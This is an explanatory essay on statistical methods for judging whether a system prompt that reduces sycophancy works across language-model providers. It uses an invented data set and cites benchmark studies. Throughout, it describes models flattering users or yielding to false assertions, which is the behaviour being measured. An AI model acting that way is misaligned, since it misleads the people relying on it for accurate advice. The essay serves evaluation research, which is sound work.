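# Judging whether an intervention works across language model providers when each test is too small to be conclusive

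## What is claimed when a prompt is said to work across providers?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might praise a weak business plan because its author sounds proud of it, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. One easy remedy is a system prompt, a standing instruction, sometimes very short, that the model receives before the user's messages. An instruction in *SWAY* (2026), a study of how to measure and reduce sycophancy, includes the lines "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the companies that run chatbots can add such text without the user doing anything. A prompt that worked on every provider's models would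 therefore be useful.

Suppose an evaluator tests a prompt for reducing sycophancy on models from several companies. Every model becomes less sycophantic, but no single result is statistically significant, and some of the models were hardly sycophantic to begin with. Whether the prompt "works across providers" depends a good deal on which meaning is intended, and the phrase has at least four. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

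### Items, arms, graders and providers

The *intervention* is the change being tested, here the added instruction. An *arm* is one of the two conditions compared, with or without the intervention. An *item* is one test question or scenario. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 390 sycophancy items. Each item gives a plan and a character for a simulated user who presses the model over five messages. The *baseline rate* is how often the behaviour occurs without the intervention. In *FIGS*, it ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

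The *grader* is the person or, more often, the language model that classifies responses as sycophantic or not. The FIGS grader scored each conversation from 1 to 4, and a score of 2 or more counted as a failure. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with human labels was 0.75 on one set of conversations and 0.63 on a second, held-out set. The human labellers' agreement with each other was 0.60.

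A grader also needs a definition of sycophancy, and researchers have not settled on one. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. In their review, Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social validation in advice. A claim that a prompt reduces sycophancy therefore covers only the kind that the test items provoke and the grader recognises.

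A *provider* is the company or laboratory that trains and supplies a model, and a *model family* is a set of models from one provider that share a lineage, such as successive versions or sizes. The eight models in FIGS come from seven providers, because OpenAI supplied two of them. Counting providers separately from models matters if models from the same provider resemble each other, and there is some evidence that they do. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, put 38 models under social pressure and recorded 17 features of how each one held its position or gave way. Six of those features varied by provider, and release date did not explain the differences. A study of one family therefore supports only a narrow claim. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) tested prompts on one provider's models, limits its model comparison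 to that family, and names the lack of replication across providers as its main limitation.

The last term is the *repeated sample*, a further answer from the same model to the same item. Answers vary from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeated sampling helps with this variation but doesn't add new items. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, the design effect, which equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. Fifty items answered four times each make 200 answers. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and those 200 answers would carry about as much information as 80 independent ones.

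### An invented example

The following data set is invented. An evaluator writes 100 items and splits them at random into two halves of 50. Five providers, A to E, supply one model each. Every model answers each item once, with one half given without the anti-sycophancy prompt and the other half with it. The split is the same for all five models. A grader marks each response as sycophantic or not. Provider A's model gives 12 sycophantic responses out of 50 without the prompt and 7 out of 50 with it.

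The *percentage-point difference* is the simplest summary. Provider A's rate falls from 24% to 14%, a drop of 10 percentage points. Readers often confuse this with the relative drop, which is about 42%.

The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of rates. The odds are the number of sycophantic responses divided by the number of other responses. They are 12/38, or 0.32, without the prompt and 7/43, or 0.16, with it. The odds ratio is the odds with the prompt divided by the odds without it, which gives 0.52. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

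Both numbers would have been different with other items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value because of that draw. For a rate p measured on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Provider A's rate has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76/50), or about 6.0 points, without the prompt and about 4.9 points with it. If the two rates come from separate sets of items, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. That gives 7.8 points, nearly as large as the 10-point fall.

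A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For provider A it runs from −5 to 25 points, so the data are compatible with a prompt that makes this model somewhat more sycophantic or one that makes it far less so. The "95%" describes the method over many uses, not any single interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that, on average, 95% of such intervals will contain the true effect if the assumptions behind them hold.

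The *p-value* starts from a supposition, usually the null hypothesis that the prompt does nothing. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis, and every other assumption of the test, were correct. Under the null hypothesis provider A's two arms share a single rate, best estimated as 19 in 100. The standard error of the difference is still about 7.8 points, and the fall divided by it gives a z value of 1.27. (Miller's formula, which keeps the two rates separate, gives 1.29. Nothing here hangs on the choice.)

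The *two-sided* p-value, which covers both rises and falls, is 0.20, and the *one-sided* p-value, which covers only falls, is 0.10. *Failing the Future*, a report of three failed attempts to replicate a psychology experiment, explains that when the result goes against the prediction, the one-sided p-value is one minus half the two-sided one. If provider A's count had risen from 7 to 12, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.90, and no rise, however large, could have been significant. An evaluator who would want to know that the prompt had backfired therefore has a good reason to prefer the two-sided test. Either way, the evaluator should choose the test before seeing the data, as *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* advises.

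By convention a result is significant when p is at or below 0.05. That requires a z value of about 1.96 in a two-sided test and 1.645 in a one-sided test. The five invented results look like this:

| Provider | Sycophantic without prompt (of 50) | Sycophantic with prompt (of 50) | Fall in percentage points | Odds ratio | Approximate z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 10 | 0.52 | 1.27 | 0.10 |
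| B | 9 | 5 | 8 | 0.51 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.15 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The effect is not statistically significant for any provider, even on the more lenient one-sided test. The prompt did best at provider A in percentage points, but by the odds ratio it did best at provider E, where the number of sycophantic responses fell from one to zero.

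The z values in the lower rows overstate the evidence because they rely on a bell-curve approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed by simulation that intervals built on this approximation are usually too narrow when there are few items. Provider E is an extreme case. Its rate with the prompt is 0 out of 50, so the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, although fifty answers cannot prove that the model is never sycophantic. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible arrangements of the data directly. Provider E gave only one sycophantic response across both arms. If the prompt does nothing, that response lands in the arm without the prompt half the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5 and the 0.16 in the table is much too optimistic. The paper adds that Fisher's test errs on the cautious side, especially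 in small samples, but a single response is weak evidence under any reasonable test.

Reading the table as five findings of no effect would be just as wrong. Greenland and colleagues insist that a p-value above 0.05 means only that the null hypothesis is one of many hypotheses that fit the data reasonably well. For provider A, a true fall of 10 points fits the data better than no fall. Whether 50 items per arm could have revealed such a fall depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real.

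### Four things "it generalises" can mean

Loose use of this word has already caused trouble in a neighbouring debate. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* examines a published conclusion that "more generalizable solutions" to the sameness of model outputs must come from training. It separates a strong reading of that conclusion from a weaker one, and argues that the evidence supports neither. With a sycophancy prompt, an evaluator who says that it generalises across providers could mean any of these:

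- It works on average over the tested models.
- It works in at least some of the tested models.
- It works in every one of the tested models.
- It will work in a provider not yet tested.

The claim about the average concerns the mean effect across providers, which in the invented example is a fall of 6 percentage points. Its support depends on how precisely the five tests together estimate that mean, so no provider's result has to be significant alone. The weakness of the claim is that it can be true even if the prompt makes some models more sycophantic. A prompt that lowered sycophancy by 10 points in four models and raised it by 10 points in the fifth would also average a 6-point fall.

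To show that the prompt works in at least some of the models, an evaluator would normally point to a provider with a convincing result, but no provider here has one. A lone significant result among five tests would also need to be stronger than if it came from the only test. If the prompt did nothing anywhere and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Good evidence that the true average effect is a fall also supports the claim, because at least one model's true effect must then be a fall, but it doesn't show which models are affected.

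The claim that a prompt works for every provider is a claim about the worst case, so a precise average can't establish it. Each provider needs adequate evidence of its own, and the claim is only as well supported as the weakest result. FIGS reports such evidence for all eight of its models. Under a prompt that told models to prioritise accuracy, the confidence interval for each model's sycophancy rate lay entirely below that model's baseline interval. In the invented data, every *observed* count went down, but for provider E the conclusion that the prompt works would rest on one response.

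The claim about an untested provider differs because it treats the tested providers as a sample. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for benchmark questions. It separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, which has wider intervals because the benchmark contains only a selection of them. Generalizing from five tested providers to a sixth is similar, with providers in place of questions. For that purpose the evaluator has five observations, however many questions each model answered. Another thousand questions per provider would settle what the prompt does in providers A to E but leave its effect in the sixth uncertain to the extent that providers truly differ.

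Five providers is a very small sample. *GYROval* makes a related point about ranking language models, where each model has to count as one cluster of data. It cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections need roughly 50 clusters, and warns that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Evaluators also seldom choose providers at random, and a sixth provider may train its models quite differently from the five that were convenient to test. So even proof that the prompt works in all five would not be enough to show that it works in a sixth. That would also take evidence on how much the effect varies between providers, and some reason to think the sixth is similar to the others.

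## What can one small test show?

In the invented data, provider C's model gave 6 sycophantic responses out of 50 without the prompt and 3 out of 50 with it. If these were the true rates, the prompt would halve this model's sycophancy, from 12% to 6%, and most evaluators would call that a success. Yet if they repeated the test many times with 50 new items in each arm, most of the results would not be statistically significant.

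### How many items it takes to detect a halving

The power of a test depends on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error. In the earlier formula, p(1 − p) is 0.1056 at a rate of 12% and 0.0564 at 6%. With 50 items in each arm, the standard error of the difference is therefore √((0.1056 + 0.0564)/50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the true fall of 6 points is 1.05 standard errors.

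A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed fall of at least 1.96 standard errors, so chance has to make the observed fall at least 0.91 standard errors larger than the true one. On a bell curve that happens about 18% of the time, which is the test's power, so the test misses a real halving more than four times in five. A one-sided test would raise the power to 28%, while Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, would lower it to about 9%.

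Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. For that, the true fall has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies below 0.84. Setting 0.06 equal to 2.80 × √(0.162/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 2.80² × 0.162 / 0.06² ≈ 353 items per arm

That is seven times as many as the invented evaluation used. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, smaller effects require many more items. Detecting a fall from 12% to 9% would take about 1,635 items per arm. Rarity also makes testing harder. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that for sufficiently rare harms, no benchmark of feasible size can provide informative evidence of safety.

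Miller gave the general formula for language model evaluations in 2024:

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

The first bracket is the 2.80 from above, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The σ² terms measure how much a model's answers to the same item vary, K is the number of answers per item, and ω² measures how much the true difference varies from item to item. Miller wrote the formula for comparing two models, but it applies equally to one model with and without a prompt. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions.

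The formula assumes that both arms answer the same items, so that an item's difficulty largely cancels out. The invented evaluation gave each arm its own half of the items and lost that advantage. If each item's scores in the two arms had a correlation of 0.5, about 185 items, each answered once in each arm, would detect the halving with 80% power. Repeated answers help too, but only by reducing the σ² terms. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (How to divide a fixed budget among providers is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

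All these figures also assume independent items, and items written from a common template may be far from independent. Qiu (2026) measured the effect on maths problems in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the target score only 51% of the time.

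The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. If an evaluator wrote 353 sycophancy items from templates, ten per template, and items from the same template were that strongly correlated, the design effect would be 7.7 and the items would carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. The correlation might be much lower. Qiu estimated a typical correlation of only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository.

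Underpowered tests were common in language research well before anyone tested chatbots for sycophancy. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined claimed improvements on GLUE, then a standard benchmark made up of several language tasks. One task had 147 test examples, enough to detect an improvement of about 5.3 points with 80% power, but the average improvement claimed on it was 1.7 points. They estimated that only 46% of the claims they collected came from adequately powered comparisons.

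They also recommended simulation for cases where no simple formula works. The researcher assumes an effect, simulates thousands of data sets with that effect, runs the planned test on each one and counts how often the result is significant.

### Wrong signs and exaggerated effects

A test with 18% power still gets the direction right about 85% of the time, because the estimate shows a fall unless chance pushes it more than 1.05 standard errors below the true value. The two arms can also tie, since responses are counted in whole numbers. An exact calculation that includes ties shows the arm with the prompt having fewer sycophantic responses in 81% of tests, the same number in 8% and more in 11%.

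One observed fall in sycophancy is weak evidence that the prompt works. Ignoring ties, a useless prompt would produce a fall half the time, and a prompt that halves sycophancy would produce one only about 1.7 times as often.

The size of the estimate is a bigger problem. To be significant, an observed fall must exceed 1.96 × 5.7, or about 11 points, which is nearly twice the true fall of 6. An evaluator who reports only significant results will therefore exaggerate an effect of this size, even if each test was run honestly.

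Card and colleagues describe two errors of this kind, using terms from Gelman and Carlin (2014). A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong *sign*, such as a significant rise when the prompt really lowers sycophancy. A Type M error is a significant result that exaggerates the *magnitude*. In the example, fewer than 1% of significant results would have the wrong sign, but the average significant fall would be about 14 points, or 2.4 times the true one. Larger samples shrink the exaggeration, as these calculations for a true fall from 12% to 6% show:

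| Items per arm | Chance that the estimate shows a fall | Power | Smallest significant fall (points) | Average significant fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85% | 18% | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 93% | 32% | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 98% | 56% | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 353 | over 99% | 80% | 4.2 | 6.7 |

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested whether the wording of a prompt changes how well eight models answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On 77 questions, one small model scored 53% with a minimal prompt and 70% when told to reply with only a letter. The differences among the three prompts tested were significant (p = 0.010). On 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63.2% and 62.7% with those two prompts, and the p-value was 0.617. If Ku had stopped at 77 questions, the paper might have reported a 17-point effect of prompting. With eight independent tests,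 chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower about 8% of the time.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The test on provider C would be non-significant 95% of the time if the prompt did nothing and 82% of the time if it halved sycophancy. A non-significant result is thus only about 1.16 times as likely under no effect as under a halving, so an evaluator who thought the two equally plausible beforehand should hardly change their mind. With 353 items per arm, the same result would be nearly five times as likely under no effect (95% against 20%), which would make it substantial evidence against a halving.

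Evaluators can make a related mistake when they compare providers. Suppose that provider A's count had fallen from 12 to 3 instead of to 7. That 18-point fall would be significant (two-sided p = 0.009), while provider B's 8-point fall would still not be (p = 0.25). An evaluator might then report that the prompt works on A's model but not on B's.

That report would need a test of the 10-point difference between the two falls. Each fall has a standard error of about 6.9 points, so if the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(6.9² + 6.9²), or about 9.8 points. The z value is 1.0 and the p-value is 0.31. Even in this altered example, with one clear success and one apparent failure, the data give little reason to think that the prompt affects A and B differently.

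Some evaluators respond to a non-significant result by calculating the test's power from the effect they observed. For provider C this gives 18%, the same figure as before. However, the earlier calculation assumed a true fall from 12% to 6%, while this one takes that fall from the data, so the "observed power" only restates the p-value of 0.29. A result exactly at the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%, and any weaker result has less. Reporting low observed power therefore just repeats that the result was not significant.

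Card and colleagues advise against the practice and recommend calculating power for a range of possible effects. For a sycophancy prompt, the most useful effect size to use is probably the smallest improvement that would make the prompt worth adopting, which an evaluator can decide without looking at the data.

### How to show that an effect is negligible

An evaluator who wants to claim that a prompt makes no practical difference needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first sets a margin, below which a difference would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin in either direction. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests each direction separately, and the evaluator can claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

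*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, applied the usual rule for equivalence. It compared two settings for the randomness of models' answers, using five models from different providers, and counted the settings as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay wholly inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the rule combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

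*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing is detectable in a small enough evaluation. If a non-significant result established equivalence, the easiest way to establish it would be to test as little as possible. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, because a small sample makes the confidence interval wide and the claim of equivalence fails.

The conclusion then depends on the margin, which needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that was only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reported results for wider margins. A difference can be statistically significant and still be negligible relative to the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language than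 in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10.

For provider C, the 90% interval runs from about −3 to 15 points, so with a margin of 5 points the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Even if both arms had come out at 12%, the interval would have extended 10.7 points to either side of zero, still too wide to establish equivalence. Showing that a prompt makes little difference can take more data than showing that it works. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points when the prompt does nothing and the rate is 12%, the evaluator would need about 724 items per arm.

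Ku's LSAT study shows both outcomes. It tested eight models on 1,037 questions with three prompts: a minimal one, one with an expert persona and a detailed method, and one that allowed only a letter in reply. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly across the prompts. Ku then tested for equivalence within 2 points, making nine comparisons per model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed eight, Kimi K2 Thinking passed five, and QwQ-32B passed four. The two small models, which their developer had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, passed none.

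Ku concludes that prompt design does not matter for the frontier models. The equivalence tests fully support this for two of the six models and mostly support it for two more. For the small models, nobody knows whether the prompts make a difference of 2 points.

Another of Ku's experiments, which shuffled the order of the answer choices, may explain why the small models failed even though their average scores were about as steady as the others'. Shuffling changed whether GPT-5 was right on only 5 of the 1,037 questions. For one of the small models it changed 308, with 150 going from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but they add noise. The standard error of the difference between the two average scores is √308/1,037, or 1.7 points. The 90% interval therefore extends 2.8 points to either side, so that model would have failed a 2-point equivalence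 test even if the two scores had been identical.

### Choosing a method for small samples

Most of the calculations above use the bell-curve approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals for a single model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend using a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval is an older formula for a single rate that works better in small samples. A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each true rate was before the test, and updates it with the data.

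A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that the prompt works, which is usually what evaluators want to know. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand in each arm, provider C's data give a probability of about 84% that the prompt lowers its model's sycophancy. This figure is close to the earlier 85% only by coincidence. The 85% was the chance of *observing* a fall if the prompt truly halved the rate, while the 84% is calculated from the observed counts and depends on the prior. A sceptic who thought beforehand that most such prompts do almost nothing would reach a much weaker conclusion from the same data.

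A more recent simulation study, Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), compared methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. When both arms answer the same items, he recommends the Bonett–Price interval, a small-sample adjustment of the usual formula, which was more reliable in the worst cases than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. He advises against the bootstrap, a popular way to build an interval by resampling the data. On paired yes-or-no scores, none of its variants reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo has not yet validated his recommended intervals for designs with separate items in each arm, so his results don't settle how to analyse the invented data, but they are another reason to pair the items next time.

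He also warns against running significance tests directly on the scores of a language model grader. If the grader's bias differs between the arms, the test can show an effect that isn't there. This can happen when the prompt makes responses longer and the grader scores long responses too highly. In his simulations with yes-or-no scores, the risk was smaller when the grader agreed more closely with human labels, but it didn't disappear. He recommends having people label a random sample of the responses, using those labels to estimate the grader's bias, and correcting the whole analysis for it.

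Even a very large test can leave small differences unresolved when an evaluator makes many comparisons. *evalci* reanalyses nine models' published scores on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correction for that number, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. By the ordinary formula, each of those three gaps, which were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. The reanalysis had to treat the scores as unpaired because the models' individual answers were not public. A paired test might have separated some of these neighbours.

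## What changes when the behaviour is already rare?

Without the prompt, provider E's model gave one sycophantic response out of 50, so the prompt could have removed at most one. This is a *floor effect*, where the behaviour is already so rare, or scores are already so near the bottom of the scale, that a test has little room to detect a reduction. Provider D's model had the same problem, with three sycophantic responses. With 50 items per arm, neither test could have shown a significant reduction, even if the prompt had eliminated sycophancy.

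### How many cases a significant result needs

If the prompt does nothing, each sycophantic response is about equally likely to occur in either arm. The chance that five out of five occur in the arm without the prompt is then roughly (1/2)⁵, or 3%, and a two-sided test doubles it. Fisher's exact test, which also accounts for the 50 items in each arm, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.056 for a fall from 5 to 0 and 0.027 for a fall from 6 to 0. A model therefore has to give at least six sycophantic responses without the prompt before a two-sided test can detect even their complete disappearance at the 5% level, or at least five for a one-sided test.

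The table applies this to the invented data. The third column gives the highest with-prompt count that would still have been significant on a two-sided Fisher test.

| Provider | Sycophantic without prompt (of 50) | Highest significant count with prompt | Reduction this requires | One-sided p of the actual result, bell curve | One-sided p of the actual result, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
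| B | 9 | 1 | 89% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 100% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| D | 3 | none | impossible | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| E | 1 | none | impossible | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Provider D might have had an unlucky draw of items, but most other draws would also have been inconclusive. If its true baseline rate is 6% and the prompt eliminates sycophancy completely, the test can detect the effect only when the model gives six or more sycophantic responses out of 50 without the prompt. That would happen only about 8% of the time, so the test would miss the effect about 92% of the time.

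The six-case requirement hardly depends on the number of items. Six cases against zero gives a p-value of about 0.03 whether each arm has 50 items or 5,000, and extra items help only because they produce more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a model with a true baseline rate of 2%, the evaluator would need about 400 items per arm if the intervention eliminates the behaviour completely, and about 2,300 if it halves the rate.

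The bell-curve approximation hides most of this because it spreads probability smoothly over all values, while provider E's single response could only produce a fall or a rise of 2 points. The approximate p-values barely change from A to E, but the exact ones more than triple. An evaluator who looked only at z values would think the five tests were about equally informative.

Finding zero cases with the prompt also doesn't show that the true rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 6%, there would still be about a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of seeing no sycophantic responses in 50. By the *rule of three*, when an event happens 0 times in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n. (This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.) Provider E's true rate with the prompt could therefore be as high as about 6%, three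 times the 2% observed without it, so the data can't rule out that the prompt made this model more sycophantic. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 responses without a single case.

### Does the prompt work better where there is more to remove?

In percentage points, the invented prompt looks five times as effective at provider A as at provider E. But the odds ratios for A, B and C are all close to one half, so on this scale the prompt had about the same effect on all three models. The odds ratios for D and E are lower, but they are based on so few sycophantic responses that one more with the prompt would have moved E's from 0 to 1.

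Percentage points and odds are both valid scales. Suppose a prompt halves the odds of sycophancy in every model. A model with a baseline rate of 24% would fall to 13.6%, a drop of more than 10 points, and a model with a baseline of 2% would fall to 1%, a drop of one point. An evaluator who compared percentage points would report a tenfold difference between the two models, though the prompt had the same effect on the odds in both. Psychologists call such a difference a *removable interaction*, because a change of scale can make it disappear.

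The choice of scale also affects the comparison in real data. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to prioritise accuracy, the sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gemini's drop was more than twice as large in percentage points (57 against 24), but the relative reductions were nearly identical, with about 11% of the original sycophancy remaining in each model. On the odds scale, the effect was again larger for Gemini, with an odds ratio of 0.04 against 0.08.

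The claim that a prompt works better on some providers is incomplete until the evaluator names a scale. Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many bad conversations a prompt would prevent. A ratio is usually better for judging whether the prompt acts on different models in the same way, although the effect may not be constant on any scale. But if a prompt truly lowers sycophancy in one model and raises it in another, the two effects have opposite signs whether they are measured in percentage points, relative change or odds.

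### A ceiling, and two false ones

An intervention meant to make something more common can run into the opposite limit, a *ceiling effect*. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, audited the advice that six models from four providers give on quitting smoking. They put four questions to each model in the voice of twelve invented users, from a 16-year-old student to a retired pharmacist, and repeated every question five times. They then did the same with a system prompt listing core medical facts that every user should receive. One of their measures was how often a response named a prescription medication for quitting:

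| Model | Without prompt | With prompt | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 88% | +40 (26 to 53) |
| Claude Haiku | 73% | 97% | +24 (15 to 33) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 94% | +19 (9 to 28) |
| Claude Sonnet | 85% | 96% | +11 (3 to 20) |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 82% | +11 (−3 to 25) |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 78% | −10 (−24 to 3) |

The rise was significant for the first four models. Yousefi and colleagues attribute the other two results to high baseline rates, but their numbers don't support this for GPT-5.5. Its baseline was 70%, lower than that of three models with a significant rise, so it had more room to increase. Its estimated rise was also as large as Claude Sonnet's, but its results varied more from question to question and user to user, which made its interval wider.

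Grok 4.3's result is odder because its combined rate fell, and a ceiling can only hide a rise. One of the four questions was about quitting while pregnant, and the prompt told models not to recommend these medications to pregnant users. The automated scoring counted any mention of a drug, including a warning against it. Five models kept naming the drugs to warn against them, but Grok mostly stopped naming them, and its rate on that question fell from 90% to 12%. Each question supplied a quarter of the responses, so Grok's rate on the other three must have risen from about 87% to about 100%. Grok did reach the ceiling on those three questions, but only because the prompt worked as well as it could. The drop on the pregnancy question outweighed that rise, so the combined rate made the prompt look as if it had failed.

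The paper gives the same explanation for another measure, the number of core facts out of seven that a response contained (leaving out the pregnancy question). Gemini 2.5 Flash began at 5.01 and gained a non-significant 0.14, which the paper links to its high baseline. Yet GPT-5.5 began almost as high, at 4.86, and gained 1.19. An evaluator can check the claim that a model had no room to improve by working out how much change was possible and whether models with as much room changed.

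### How much baselines differ between models

An anti-sycophancy prompt tested on several providers is likely to have much more room to reduce sycophancy in some models than in others. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) put 1,302 multiple-choice questions to 22 models, once plainly and once with a confident but false claim from a supposed expert. The *follow rate*, the share of questions on which the model gave the asserted wrong answer, ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5 to 94.0% for a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Models from one company covered most of that range, with GPT-4 at 80.3% and GPT-4.1 at 10.2%.

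Five of the 22 models had follow rates below 12%, the rate at which 50 items yield six cases on average. At GPT-5's rate, 50 items would yield six or more cases less than 1% of the time, so a small test of any anti-sycophancy prompt on that model would be close to pointless.

Even the 3.6% follow rate overstates how much an intervention could reduce deference. GPT-5 gave the asserted wrong answer 47 times, but the breakdown of its responses shows that in 35 of those cases it had chosen the same wrong answer before anyone asserted it. Only 12 answers changed to match the user's. A prompt that removed all deference would leave the other 35 unchanged, unless it also made the model better at the questions, so the follow rate would stop falling at about 2.7%.

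### Floors that the grader creates

A language model grader can create a much higher floor. Two numbers describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly sycophantic responses that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of other responses that it correctly passes. The rate that the evaluator measures is then:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

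If the true rate is zero, the measured rate is 1 − specificity, the grader's false-positive rate.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compares its grader's labels on 299 responses with the majority label from three of its authors. The grader flagged all 131 responses that the human majority considered inappropriately agreeable, but also 24 of the 168 it considered fine, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 85.7%. At that error rate, the grader would flag about 14% of responses from a model that was never sycophantic.

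Suppose such a grader had scored provider C's responses, and the prompt truly halves this model's sycophancy from 12% to 6%. The measured rates would be 24.6% and 19.4%. The measured fall would be 5.1 points instead of 6, and the relative reduction would be 21% instead of 50%. The higher rates also add random noise, so the number of items needed for 80% power rises from 353 per arm to about 1,013.

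The 14% probably doesn't apply to every test. The grader disagreed with the human majority more often on responses that had divided the humans, so a test with fewer borderline responses would have a lower floor. In the invented data, provider E's model had one flagged response in 100 across both arms, which would be very unlikely if the grader wrongly flagged 14% of clean responses. But a false-positive rate of 2% would be enough to produce one flagged response in 50, and provider E's whole "improvement" might then be a single grading error.

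Other checks on graders show how much their errors vary. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how models use long-term memories of a user. Its reported accuracy figures on 50 labelled responses imply that the grader flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable ones (26%), though with so few responses the true rate could be far lower or higher. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that graders also miss cases, which makes a model look closer to the floor than it is. In its review of 530 cases on which two model graders had disagreed, 520 were judged to be sycophancy. It also checked 100 cases on which the graders had agreed and found sycophancy in 10 that both had passed.

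The standard correction reverses the formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

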